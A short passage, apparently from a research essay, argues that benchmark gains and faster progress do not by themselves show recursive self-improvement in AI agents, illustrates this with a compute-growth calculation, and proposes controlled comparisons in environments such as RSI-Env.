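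Rising scores in these systems give no basis for predicting that progress will accelerate. Faster progress in calendar time wouldn't establish recursive self-improvement either, as Sunehag explains, because the resources may be growing. Suppose each improvement takes 25% more work than the last, while the available computing power grows by 50% between improvements. The tenth improvement would then need about 7.5 times as much work as the first but take only a fifth of the time. A forecast based on this kind of speedup should depend on how long the computing power can keep growing, not on the agent's skill at improving itself.

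The published results don't rule out recursive self-improvement either. A plateau in a scaffold search with frozen weights is weak evidence about a process that can train new models. Published work may also lag behind practice because, as Chen, Wang and Qu note, outsiders can observe what the leading companies do only through what those companies publish. The most informative new evidence would be a series of comparisons from the same starting point in which each improver beats the last by a growing margin at equal total cost. Environments such as RSI-Env, where agents can change the weights as well as the scaffold, would be a good place to run them.
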